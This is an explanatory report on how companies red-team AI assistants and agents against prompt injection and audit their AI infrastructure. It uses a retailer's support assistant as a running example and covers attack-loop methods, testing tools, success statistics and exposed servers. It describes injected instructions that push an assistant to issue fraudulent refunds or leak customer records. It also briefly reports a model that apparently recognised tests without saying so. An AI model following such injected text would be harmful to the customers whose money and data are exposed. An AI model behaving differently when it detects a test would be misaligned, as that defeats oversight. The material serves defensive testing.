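Controls that work well separately can weaken each other when combined. Anthropic published an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on its tests of the model. In Anthropic's products, a classifier sends requests that could involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan, a company that sells attack testing, ran an automated attacker on this setup in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. The older model answered 95% of the requests, and the attack worked on 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

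Customers use the combined system, which had a weakness that a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed. An engineer who ran only that test might have concluded that the product was almost impossible to hijack. The comparison probably favours Fable 5.1, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left it with the easier ones. Supporters of offensive testing conclude that only an attack on an assembled system shows whether its defences work.

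### Testing a model, an application or an agent

In a model test, the tester sends prompts straight to the model and reads the answers. The retailer could give a model an email with a hidden instruction and see whether the answer contains a refund request. This takes few resources and helps a company choose between models, but it doesn't test anything the retailer's engineers built.

An application test also covers the system prompt, the document search, the gateway and the content detectors. It might reveal that the search function returns supplier contracts, or that the gateway skips its checks on long emails. The tester still judges the output text.

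An agent test includes the model's tools and permissions, along with a copy of the data they give access to. The tester can then check whether money moved or a customer's address left the company. If the model proposes a forbidden refund and an action control blocks it, the agent passes the test even though the model failed.

Results from one setting are a poor guide to another, so a retailer whose assistant reads emails can't rely on tests of the same model doing other work. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

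Passing a test of the whole agent doesn't show which control stopped the attack. If the refund rule blocks every attempt, the content detector may be doing nothing, and nobody will notice until an attacker targets something the rule doesn't cover. Engineers should repeat part of the test with one control switched off. Anthropic did this with its detector for injected instructions in tool results. With the detector on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 31 to 18.

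### The automated test loop

An automated tester repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Choose a goal. "Obtain a refund on an order that belongs to someone else" is specific enough to judge. "Make the assistant misbehave" is not.
2. Generate an attempt. A program can take one from a library of known attacks, or an attacking model can write a new one.
3. Run it in a safe copy of the system. The retailer's copy would contain invented customers, a test account at the payment provider and a mailbox that can't send anything outside the company. The program resets the data after each attempt so that one refund doesn't affect the next run.
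4. Judge the outcome. For a refund, the program compares the payment records before and after.
5. Revise the attempt. If a detector blocked the email, the attacking model changes the wording. If the assistant read the instruction and ignored it, the model tries a different pretext or hides the instruction in an attachment.
6. Record the text, the tool calls, the verdict, and the exact version of the model and its settings. Engineers need all of these to reproduce a success.

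OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI built it because its existing testing methods did not scale and its latest models scored so well on common tests that the tests revealed little. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, discarding attacks that fail and developing those that work. This revision distinguishes it from testing that runs through a fixed list of attacks.

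The attacking agent also needs a sandbox because it reads text from the system under test. T Y and Nath (2026) warn in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that hostile text can make such an agent attack the wrong target.

### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Three open-source tools cover much of this loop, and a company can start with any of them without buying a product.

| Tool | Who develops it | How it works | Where it would suit the retailer |
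|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Runs a library of ready-made attacks and scores the answers | A quick comparison before changing models |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Supplies Python components for building attacks, including long conversations in which an attacking model responds to each answer | Attacks that a specialist designs for this assistant |
| promptfoo | Its own team, which OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire | Generates attacks from a description of the application and runs them from a configuration file | Repeated tests before each software release |

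The tools overlap more than the table shows. Garak has some attacks that adapt, PyRIT comes with ready-made ones, and promptfoo can hold multi-turn conversations. In practice, they differ in the work they require. An engineer can run garak from the command line in an afternoon, while PyRIT suits someone who can program and already has an attack in mind. Promptfoo fits most easily into the automatic checks that developers run on new code.

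All three come from companies with an interest in AI sales, or soon will. A company that tests OpenAI's models with promptfoo may want to repeat some of the tests with another tool, although anyone can read promptfoo's code and see which tests it runs.

None of the tools has a record of who owns order 7730. A general scorer that reads only the assistant's answer could count "I have refunded $180" as a successful attack even if the payment provider refused the refund. The retailer's engineers have to connect the tool to the test payment account and write their own check of who owns the order and whether the refund went through.

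### What human testers add

People are better than software at finding a new kind of attack, but once they have found one, software is better at trying thousands of versions of it. A fraud investigator at the retailer, for example, knows which excuses dishonest customers use. A tester who talks to the purchasing team might learn that suppliers can edit their own product manuals, which gives outsiders a route of attack that nobody had listed. OpenAI combines manual, automated and mixed testing, and brings in outside experts for both manual and automated work.

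The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how much more often an AI agent can be hijacked when a determined team develops new attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack already in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

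The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, so they did not depend on details of the office tasks. The model dates from October 2024, so 81% is not an estimate for current models. The comparison is still useful because anyone who had relied on the older attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later, larger public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence of poor security. The more useful findings are that failure rates differed sharply between models and that more capable models were not always safer.

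Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. If the retailer runs its assistant on a cheap model, attacks that beat stronger models are a good starting point for testing it. Withstanding attacks developed against a weak model is much less evidence that the assistant is secure than withstanding those developed against a strong one.

### What a test without successes proves

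Suppose the loop makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, just below the usual 5% statistical cut-off. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

Attack attempts are rarely independent. Three hundred rewordings of one email are closer to one attempt than to 300, because most will fail for the same reason. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios against Fable 5.1, with its injection detector and a tool-call classifier switched on, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the success rate could be at most about 0.3%. If attempts in the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit is about 2.7%.

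Even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's testers had developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate outside test of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Yet *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports a success rate of 60–80% for one targeted attack in a small sample. More attempts from the same collection of scenarios would not have revealed that weakness.

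### Why repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, performed on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

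If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 4.7%, this formula gives a result close to the observed success rate at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance every time | Two groups of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
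| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The gap arises because some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, so most later attempts are made on targets where they almost never succeed. The last column shows the success rates we would expect if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working on 63% of the targets and no chance on the other 37%. This split is invented, and real targets surely vary more gradually, but it reproduces all three figures to within about half a percentage point. Attempts that resemble each other have a similar effect, since an attacker learns little by repeating an idea that has already failed.

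CAISI's tests fit this explanation. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula would predict almost 100%. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others. A company should therefore measure repeated attempts directly, because the first attempt alone understates the risk and extrapolating from it can badly overstate it.

### Figures for current models

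Current models do much better against attacks that testers have collected in advance. Anthropic reports results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks from contest entries because they had worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
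| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish the results and sells the models that performed best. The attacks differ from those in the Opus 4.5 benchmark, so the two sets of figures do not show exactly how much Anthropic's models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

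Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it in the same 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded in 56.87%, and every success came through the older model that answers diverted requests. With the injection detector on, the rates fell to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1.

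Both versions of the attacker had trained on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers usually lack, so the high figures are best read as a worst case. Tests published in a single document found success rates against Opus 5 ranging from 0%, in a browser with all safeguards on, to 91%. A buyer who sees one percentage for a model needs to know which safeguards were on, who the attacker was, how many attempts they had and what they knew. Researchers have also tested published defences by attacking them with methods that adapt.

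### A test plan for the support assistant

The retailer's plan could begin with five goals. Before the tests, engineers plant unique invented details in the copied records so a program can recognise a leak.

| Attacker's goal | Route | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Refund on someone else's order | Email or attachment | The test payment account shows a refund on an order that the sender does not own |
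| Refund above $200 without a manager | Email or staff chat window | A payment above $200 goes through with no matching approval |
| Another customer's personal details | Email or altered product manual | An address planted in another customer's record appears in a reply |
| Supplier contract | Email | A phrase planted in a contract appears in a reply |
| Harmful reply, such as a request for a card number | Email or altered product manual | A judge model flags the reply and a member of staff agrees |

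For each goal, the testers prepare 300 scenarios and run each one ten times, for a total of 15,000 runs across all goals. At about four model requests per run, the test uses 60,000 requests, as many as the assistant handles in seven and a half days. A test of this size is practical for the retailer before a major release. After smaller changes, it could run a tenth of the scenarios.

The assistant is ready for release if it meets these conditions:

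- No scenario succeeds for any goal.
- If a forbidden refund does go through, the release waits until engineers have found the cause, even if a second run passes. The action controls should make such a refund impossible, so one success means that a rule has a hole in it.
- At least 97% of 500 harmless emails get the right result. Without this condition, an assistant that refused every request would pass.

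This threshold will sometimes produce the wrong result. An assistant that is vulnerable in 1 in 200 scenarios has a 22% chance of passing a 300-scenario test, and one that is vulnerable in only 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing. More scenarios would reduce both errors if the new ones differed from the old.

A persistent attacker may also get through a system that has passed its tests. If 1% of attacks work, someone who tries 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The retailer should keep its limits on refunds and watch for senders who write unusually often.

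The goals also differ in severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The retailer should report results for each goal separately, because an average can hide a rare success that would do most of the damage.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the loop finds that a hidden instruction in a product manual can make the assistant look up a customer with the same surname as the sender and include that customer's address in its email reply. The action control allows the reply because it goes only to the sender. The finding should lead to four changes.

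The engineers fix the code first. The lookup function currently accepts any name the model supplies. They change it so that, for emails, the application passes in the sender's verified address and the function returns only that customer's records. The model can then no longer retrieve the other customer's records, whatever instructions the manual contains.

The policy rule, which is enforced outside the lookup function, also forbids the mailbox assistant to read any customer record except the sender's. It still protects other customers' records if a developer adds a second lookup function and forgets the restriction. Staff who use the chat window need a separate rule because they have good reasons to look up other people.

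To update the detector, the team labels the malicious passage and several variations as attacks. They also add similar but harmless texts, such as a question about a gift for a relative with the same surname, because otherwise the detector may learn to flag every mention of such a relative. They then reset the detector's threshold. Updating the detector is the least reliable of the changes, but it may catch the same trick when it targets a different function.

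The regression test keeps the fault from returning unnoticed. It stores the altered manual, the starting data and the success condition, and runs whenever someone changes the assistant. Engineers should first confirm that the attack succeeds against the old version, since the test would always pass if the attack never worked. They also need to run it more than once. If the attack used to work in 20% of runs, a single clean run would happen 80% of the time even without a fix, but fourteen in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

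The team should hold some variations out of the detector's training data for testing, as CAISI did with its office tasks. Otherwise the detector may pass the test only because it has memorised the answers.

Some weaknesses, such as the payment key without a spending limit, need only a configuration scan to find.

### Errors by the judge

When real successes are rare, false ones can outnumber them, as with a detector's alarms. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge model that misses 10% of successes and counts 2% of failures as successes will give a success rate of 2.9% instead of 1%.

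The attacking model can make this worse because it builds on whatever the judge accepts. Over many rounds, it may become good at getting answers that only look like successes. People should read every reported success before anyone starts on a fix. They should also read a sample of the reported failures, since the judge may have missed a leak.

Programs that check the resulting data avoid most of these problems. In its browser tests, Anthropic uses a program inside each test environment to verify whether the attack worked. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing long business tasks, also verifies success with fixed checks. PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises its high success rates, so fixed checks help guard against optimistic scoring. But they can still miss cases, just as the retailer's search for a planted phrase would miss a reply that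 paraphrased the contract.

### Test copies that differ from the real system

A safe copy always leaves something out, and small differences in settings can change the results. Gray Swan found that it had run some of its earlier tests of Anthropic's models with the wrong configuration. It had labeled the tests as run without a reasoning step, but a change in default settings had switched reasoning on. If specialists can make this mistake, the retailer's engineers can too, so the test program should record the settings the model actually used.

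The copied data is another source of error. Real customers write in several languages, forward long chains of messages and attach blurred photographs. Invented emails are usually tidier, which makes both the attacks and the harmless requests easier to recognise. A test payment account may also accept requests that the real provider would refuse, or refuse requests that it would accept.

Models may also be able to tell a test from real use. Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, and found signs that it sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had. If a model behaves more carefully during tests, the assistant will look safer than it is. The retailer can reduce this risk by using realistic names, dates and order histories, and by mixing attacks into a stream of ordinary emails.

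Tests can also overstate the danger. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for. The second applies to the retailer only if somebody reads the alerts.

### Results that go out of date

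A test result applies to one version of the system. The model supplier may release an update, the gateway may switch to a backup model during an outage, or a developer may add a tool. Any of these changes can bring back a weakness that engineers thought they had fixed.

Most model updates now improve resistance to injected instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, the kind of fast, cheap model a support assistant might use. But an update can improve one behaviour and worsen another. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on the prompt injection tests, yet it refused a smaller share of openly malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared. The retailer would have to retest its staff chat window, where a dishonest employee could make such requests.

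Benchmarks change as well. In July 2026, Anthropic put the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 at 2.0% within 15 attempts, but by September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test included the switch to an older model. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier benchmark because its models' scores were too close to perfect to distinguish between them. A company that tracks its own progress should keep one fixed set of attacks for comparison and a second, regularly updated set.

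The retailer should rerun the short version of its tests on both the main and backup models after every change to the models, system prompt, tools or permissions. If the supplier can update a model without changing its name, a weekly run would catch unannounced changes.

### Whether testing reduces incidents

No study seems to have compared losses at companies that attack their own AI systems with losses at companies that don't. The published results only measure how often attacks work in tests.

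Such a study would be difficult. Suppose 4% of companies with a support assistant suffer a serious attack each year, and testing cuts that to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The companies that test would probably also have better permissions and more security staff, which could account for the result. They might also report more incidents because they would notice more of them.

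The closest available evidence is that developers can fix the weaknesses that tests reveal. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses before it releases a model widely. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier Gray Swan attacker succeeded in 7.03% of its attacks in coding tests against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic does not isolate how much of that improvement came from testing, and the stronger attacker later found many remaining weaknesses.

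The argument for attack testing is more convincing for faults in ordinary code. If a test shows that the assistant can read the wrong customer's record, engineers can change the function to block that route for every attacker. Training a model or a detector to resist one wording gives less assurance, because the next attacker may choose another. A retailer with a small testing budget would do well to spend it on the refund and lookup functions, where a finding can lead to a permanent repair.

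## The case for inventory and configuration checks

The retailer's test plan covers one support assistant. Suppose the marketing team has built a second one in its own cloud account to answer questions about kitchen appliances. If nobody tells the security team, they won't test it or put it behind the gateway. AI-SPM tools look for such systems and check their configuration.

Some of the worst faults also take no skill to exploit. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server for customer records that its owner meant for internal use but left on the internet without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. A content detector would have found no malicious instruction in those queries.

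One wrong setting can expose a large amount of data. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* describes how Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through a single misconfigured access token. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, discovered the exposure and sells AI-SPM.

### From cloud accounts to AI systems

AI-SPM grew out of cloud security posture management (CSPM). In a cloud account, any engineer can create a database in minutes and leave it open to the public by mistake. CSPM tools read the settings of everything in the account and compare them with rules. Related tools, for data security posture management, find which databases and storage folders hold sensitive data.

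Wiz says it coined the term AI-SPM, and its first AI-SPM product dates from 2023. By July 2024, Microsoft had a trial version of its own. Microsoft's *AI security posture management (Preview)* describes it as covering generative AI applications on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Microsoft later added Google's cloud, and its *AI 104* says the coverage also includes agents that customers build in Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio products.

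Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026) reports that many more suppliers adopted that label in 2025 and 2026, each with a somewhat different scope. Kovrr sells a rival kind of AI governance software, but its account of what the products have in common matches the suppliers' own documentation.

### How a scan works

A typical tool goes through five steps and repeats them continuously:

1. Connect to the company's systems. The security team gives the tool read access to cloud accounts, code repositories and business software. The tool requests a list of the contents and settings of each one through its programming interface.
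2. Identify the AI. Managed services, such as Amazon Bedrock, appear in a cloud account by name. To find the rest, the tool can look for model files on servers, AI packages in source code and configuration files for MCP servers. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* also covers training datasets, agents inside connected business software, and vector stores, which are databases that hold documents in a numerical form for searching.
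3. Record the parts of each AI system in an AI bill of materials.
4. Compare the settings with rules. The rules in Microsoft's *AI security posture management* include restricting network access to AI services and having applications prove their identity through a managed account.
5. Join the findings in a graph. Each point is a machine, an identity or a data store, and each line shows that one can reach another.

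The rules in step 4, which come partly from the supplier, can catch a public database but don't include the retailer's own policies. Kovrr argues that a company needs to define an approved state for each system, using facts that software can check, such as whether the system handles sensitive data and whether a person reviews its output. The retailer could require a spending limit on the key of any system that pays out money without review. That rule would flag the support assistant's payment key, as well as a pilot project that someone moved into production without changing its key.

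### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software packages and services that make up an AI system. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in one of those parts. If researchers report a serious bug in a package that handles document search, the retailer can look up which of its systems use that package instead of asking every team.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cyber agencies from the seven countries, published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The entries fall into seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. They add to the requirements for ordinary software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by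 the US agency CISA and its partners.

For the support assistant, the system entry would describe how a customer's email travels from the mailbox to the model supplier and back. The model entry would give the model's name, version and producer. It should also include a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file changes. The retailer can check the hash of a model it downloads, but not of one that runs on a supplier's servers.

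The weak point of an AI bill of materials is the information that goes into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used OWASP's free generator to produce bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. On the generator's own scale, the average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Every bill identified its model, and 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named any datasets. On average, the bills contained about a fifth of the possible entries on how the model works, its limitations and its evaluation.

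Model publishers are only partly responsible for the gap. Nearly every bill scored exactly 40% on one group of entries, which suggests that the generator rarely fills in the rest of that group, whatever the publisher has written. A company can therefore use the bills to find where it uses a given model, but not what data the model was trained on.

### An attack path to the retailer's customer records

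Suppose a data analyst at the retailer sets up a Jupyter notebook, a web page for writing and running code, to study which appliances customers return. She gives it a public address and turns off the password so a colleague can use it from home.

The notebook runs under a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. The engineer who created the account copied its permissions from another project, so the notebook can read the support assistant's document index. That index now includes 40,000 old support emails, which the developers added so that the assistant could find similar cases.

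Three separate checks would produce three unremarkable findings:

| Finding | Rating on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The notebook is public and has no password | Medium | It holds only product codes and return dates |
| The service account can read an index it has never used | Low | Only the retailer's own software runs under the account |
| The document index contains personal data | Low | The assistant needs the emails, and the index accepts only company accounts |

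A stranger who finds the notebook can run code in it. The cloud platform supplies the service account's credentials to any program on that machine, so the stranger's code can query the index and download the emails without involving an AI model.

These findings form a chain in the graph: internet → notebook → service account → document index → customer emails. The tool searches for chains that lead from the internet to sensitive data, which Microsoft calls "toxic" combinations, and puts each whole chain at the top of its list.

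People would struggle to find the chain by hand because each link comes from a different record. The firewall settings show that the notebook is public, the permission policy shows what the account can read, and a scan of the index shows what it contains. If the retailer had 12 public services, 60 accounts with unnecessary permissions and 9 stores of personal data, there would be 6,480 possible combinations (12 × 60 × 9). Only a few would actually be connected, and the graph reports those.

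Removing the service account's permission to read the index would stop a stranger from reaching the customer emails through the notebook. The stranger could still run code there at the retailer's expense, so the analyst should restore the password too, but removing the permission is the better first step. Suppose an old test server and a reporting tool are also public and run under the same account. Removing the permission would then close all three paths to the emails, while closing the notebook would leave two open.

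The account has never used the permission, so removing it is unlikely to break anything. If the support assistant ran under the same account, removing the permission would break its document search, so the engineers would first have to give the assistant its own account.

Wrong or missing links make a graph less reliable. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) counted 24,531 Jupyter notebooks on the internet in April 2025. Of the 379 sampled, 14% answered a request for basic system information, such as the version number, without a login, but they did not answer requests for files or to run code. An attacker can use a version number to look up known flaws, but a public notebook is often much harder to enter than the analyst's. The tool should therefore check whether a notebook requires a password before it ranks the path as urgent. The tool can also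 miss a path, for instance if the analyst had pasted a database password into her code and the tool didn't scan for passwords.

### How much AI companies run, and how much they know about

The most widely quoted figures come from Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), which draws on hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. At least 81% used managed AI services, and at least 90% ran AI software on their own infrastructure. These minimums apply to the environments Wiz observed and are not estimates of use among companies in general. Wiz's web page for the report gives 90% as the share running their own models, but the figure in the report is 63%.

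A third figure, that 25% of organisations don't know which AI services they are running, has a much weaker basis. It comes from a survey of 96 organisations by Wiz and Gatepoint Research, which Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere* summarises. Even if the 96 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 35%. In the same survey, 13% used AI-SPM. Wiz has an obvious interest in finding a large gap between AI use and AI monitoring.

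Wiz's data on indirect use is a better argument for an inventory. Among organisations that host models themselves, 18% do so only through other companies' software with a built-in model. Since 63% of all organisations in the data host models themselves, this group is about 11% of the total, and some of them may not realise that they run a model.

Wiz also found MCP servers in 80% of environments. In 5% of those, or about 4% of all environments, at least one server faced the internet. Even a small share matters if the server gives access to customer records, but the figure doesn't show how many of these servers lacked a login.

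Orca Security, a competitor of Wiz, looked at more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that 29.5% of the organisations using AI kept at least one AI key or password in an insecure place. Among users of SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, 80% kept all five of the insecure default settings that Orca checks.

### What independent internet scans find

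Researchers with no product to sell have measured exposure by looking for AI services that are reachable over the internet. Their results for MCP servers depend heavily on how they define "exposed".

Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. They examined a random selection of these open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, though the server with 5,000 customer records was an exception.

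*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to authorise access to an account. A server without OAuth can still require a key, so this does not mean that 91.8% were open to anyone. In the only scan that counted servers that let anyone call their tools, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checks 14,353 MCP servers for risky network settings, such as switched-off authentication, and finds them on 6.8% of the servers after correcting for false alarms. The same checks found no case of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Padilla reports tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers, but that test also flags tools whose definitions change without notice, and such changes may be ordinary updates. Risky network settings therefore seem more common than tool poisoning, although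 researchers write more about poisoning.

Counts of exposed Ollama installations vary even more. Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* presents a long scan done with Censys, a company that maps the internet. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a count at a single time, and insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeats an earlier search by Cisco's researchers.

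| Source | Date | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Cisco, as quoted by insecurestack | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in total | 175,108 |

These numbers don't show a trend, because the search engines and methods differ. Even the 22-fold rise between the two identical searches came partly from better indexing. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once, while a steady group of 23,000 produced most of the activity, so 23,000 is probably a better estimate of how many stay open for long periods. More than half of all the servers were on telecom networks that include home connections, so many don't belong to companies.

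None of the scans can estimate what share of companies has an exposed AI service. They do show that finding one takes little more than a search engine, so attackers can have a list of a company's exposed services before the company does.

### Short-lived agents and personal accounts

Critics of AI-SPM object that an inventory is out of date as soon as the scan ends. In Padilla's data, 193 of 464 servers had stopped responding three days later. A tool that takes one snapshot a day has about an 8% chance of catching an agent that runs for two hours. Cloud activity logs largely solve this problem for the company's own accounts. They record when someone creates or deletes a resource, so a tool that reads them can list an agent that no longer exists, if the agent had its own resource.

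Logs of a company's cloud accounts don't show shadow AI outside those accounts. An employee who pastes customer emails into a chatbot through a personal account leaves no record in the logs, and a new AI feature in already approved software may not leave one either. Shadow AI is common enough to matter. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, cites a KPMG study in which 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

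Kovrr goes further and argues that cloud-based tools miss most of the problem. It cites a Gartner prediction that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions through 2026 would come from breaches of internal policy, not attacks, and concludes that these tools are built for the other 20%. That doesn't follow, because a cloud scan can also find policy breaches. It would easily find the marketing team's secret assistant, for example.

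To find the rest, the retailer can search other records:

- Sign-on logs show which outside applications employees have connected to their company accounts.
- Network and browser records show visits to AI services from company computers.
- Expense claims show subscriptions that a team bought by itself.
- Supplier release notes announce new AI features in approved software.

These searches miss an employee who photographs a screen and uploads the picture from their own phone. An approved chatbot that is easy to use may prevent more of these uploads than any scanner. The searches also monitor staff, so the retailer should tell employees what it collects and check the legal limits first.

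### Correct settings and bad behaviour

A correctly configured assistant can still do the wrong thing. The support assistant has good reason to read old support emails. If a hidden instruction makes it copy one customer's email into a reply to another, every setting is still correct, so an AI-SPM tool has nothing to report. Only a control active during the conversation, such as live monitoring, could catch it.

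But configuration limits the harm such a mistake can do. If the retailer moves supplier contracts out of the index, no instruction can make the assistant quote them. If the developers remove names and addresses from the old emails before indexing them, the assistant can still find similar cases, but the hidden instruction can expose much less. The stranger in the notebook also gets much less, which no improvement in the model would have achieved.

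### Findings without owners

Detecting a vulnerability doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Woo reports that 99.9% of alerts about vulnerable AI packages remained open even though a fix existed. Orca, which sells detection, collected this data through its own platform, so these organisations already had a tool that could detect the flaws. The figure counts alerts rather than companies, so one outdated package on a thousand machines may account for a thousand alerts.

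The delay has also become more dangerous. In Orca's 2024 data, 0.2% of such alerts involved a flaw with a publicly available method of attack. By 2026, the share was 50.1%.

Backlogs grow quickly. If a tool reports 50 new faults a week and the staff fix 30, more than 1,000 will be waiting after a year. Ranking faults by attack path helps the staff use those 30 fixes on the ones that expose customer data. Kovrr, which sells estimates of expected loss, recommends ranking by that instead. A fault with a 2% yearly chance of causing $500,000 in damage (an expected loss of $10,000) would come before one with a 30% chance of causing $5,000 (an expected loss of $1,500). The principle is sound, but few companies can estimate a 2% chance with any confidence.

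Ranking faults achieves little unless a named person is responsible for each system. The retailer could record an owner for each inventory entry and give the owners of systems with high-ranking faults a week to respond. If nobody claims the notebook after two warnings, the security team would switch it off. Doing the same to the payment system would be reckless, but an unclaimed notebook can usually stay off until its user asks for it.

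### What ordinary cloud tools already cover

A company that already has a cloud security product may not need to buy a separate one for AI security posture management (AI-SPM). According to chrisjeffreyuk, AI-SPM is a "sub feature" of Microsoft's cloud security posture management (CSPM) product, and Kovrr expects AI-SPM to become part of broader cloud security platforms.

Most of the path to the retailer's customer emails is ordinary cloud infrastructure. A good CSPM tool could report the public notebook, the service account and its unnecessary permission without any AI features. It might not recognise that the document index holds personal data, and it probably wouldn't list the agents and MCP servers that use the index or the tools they can call. Those gaps are the main reason to buy the AI-specific product, and they matter more to a company with fifty agents than to one with two.

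Price may determine whether smaller companies buy these checks. In December 2025, Microsoft's free plan did not include AI-SPM, and the paid plan cost $5.11 a month for each billable resource. With 300 billable resources, the retailer would pay about $1,530 a month. If it already had the paid plan for its other cloud systems, the AI checks would cost nothing extra.

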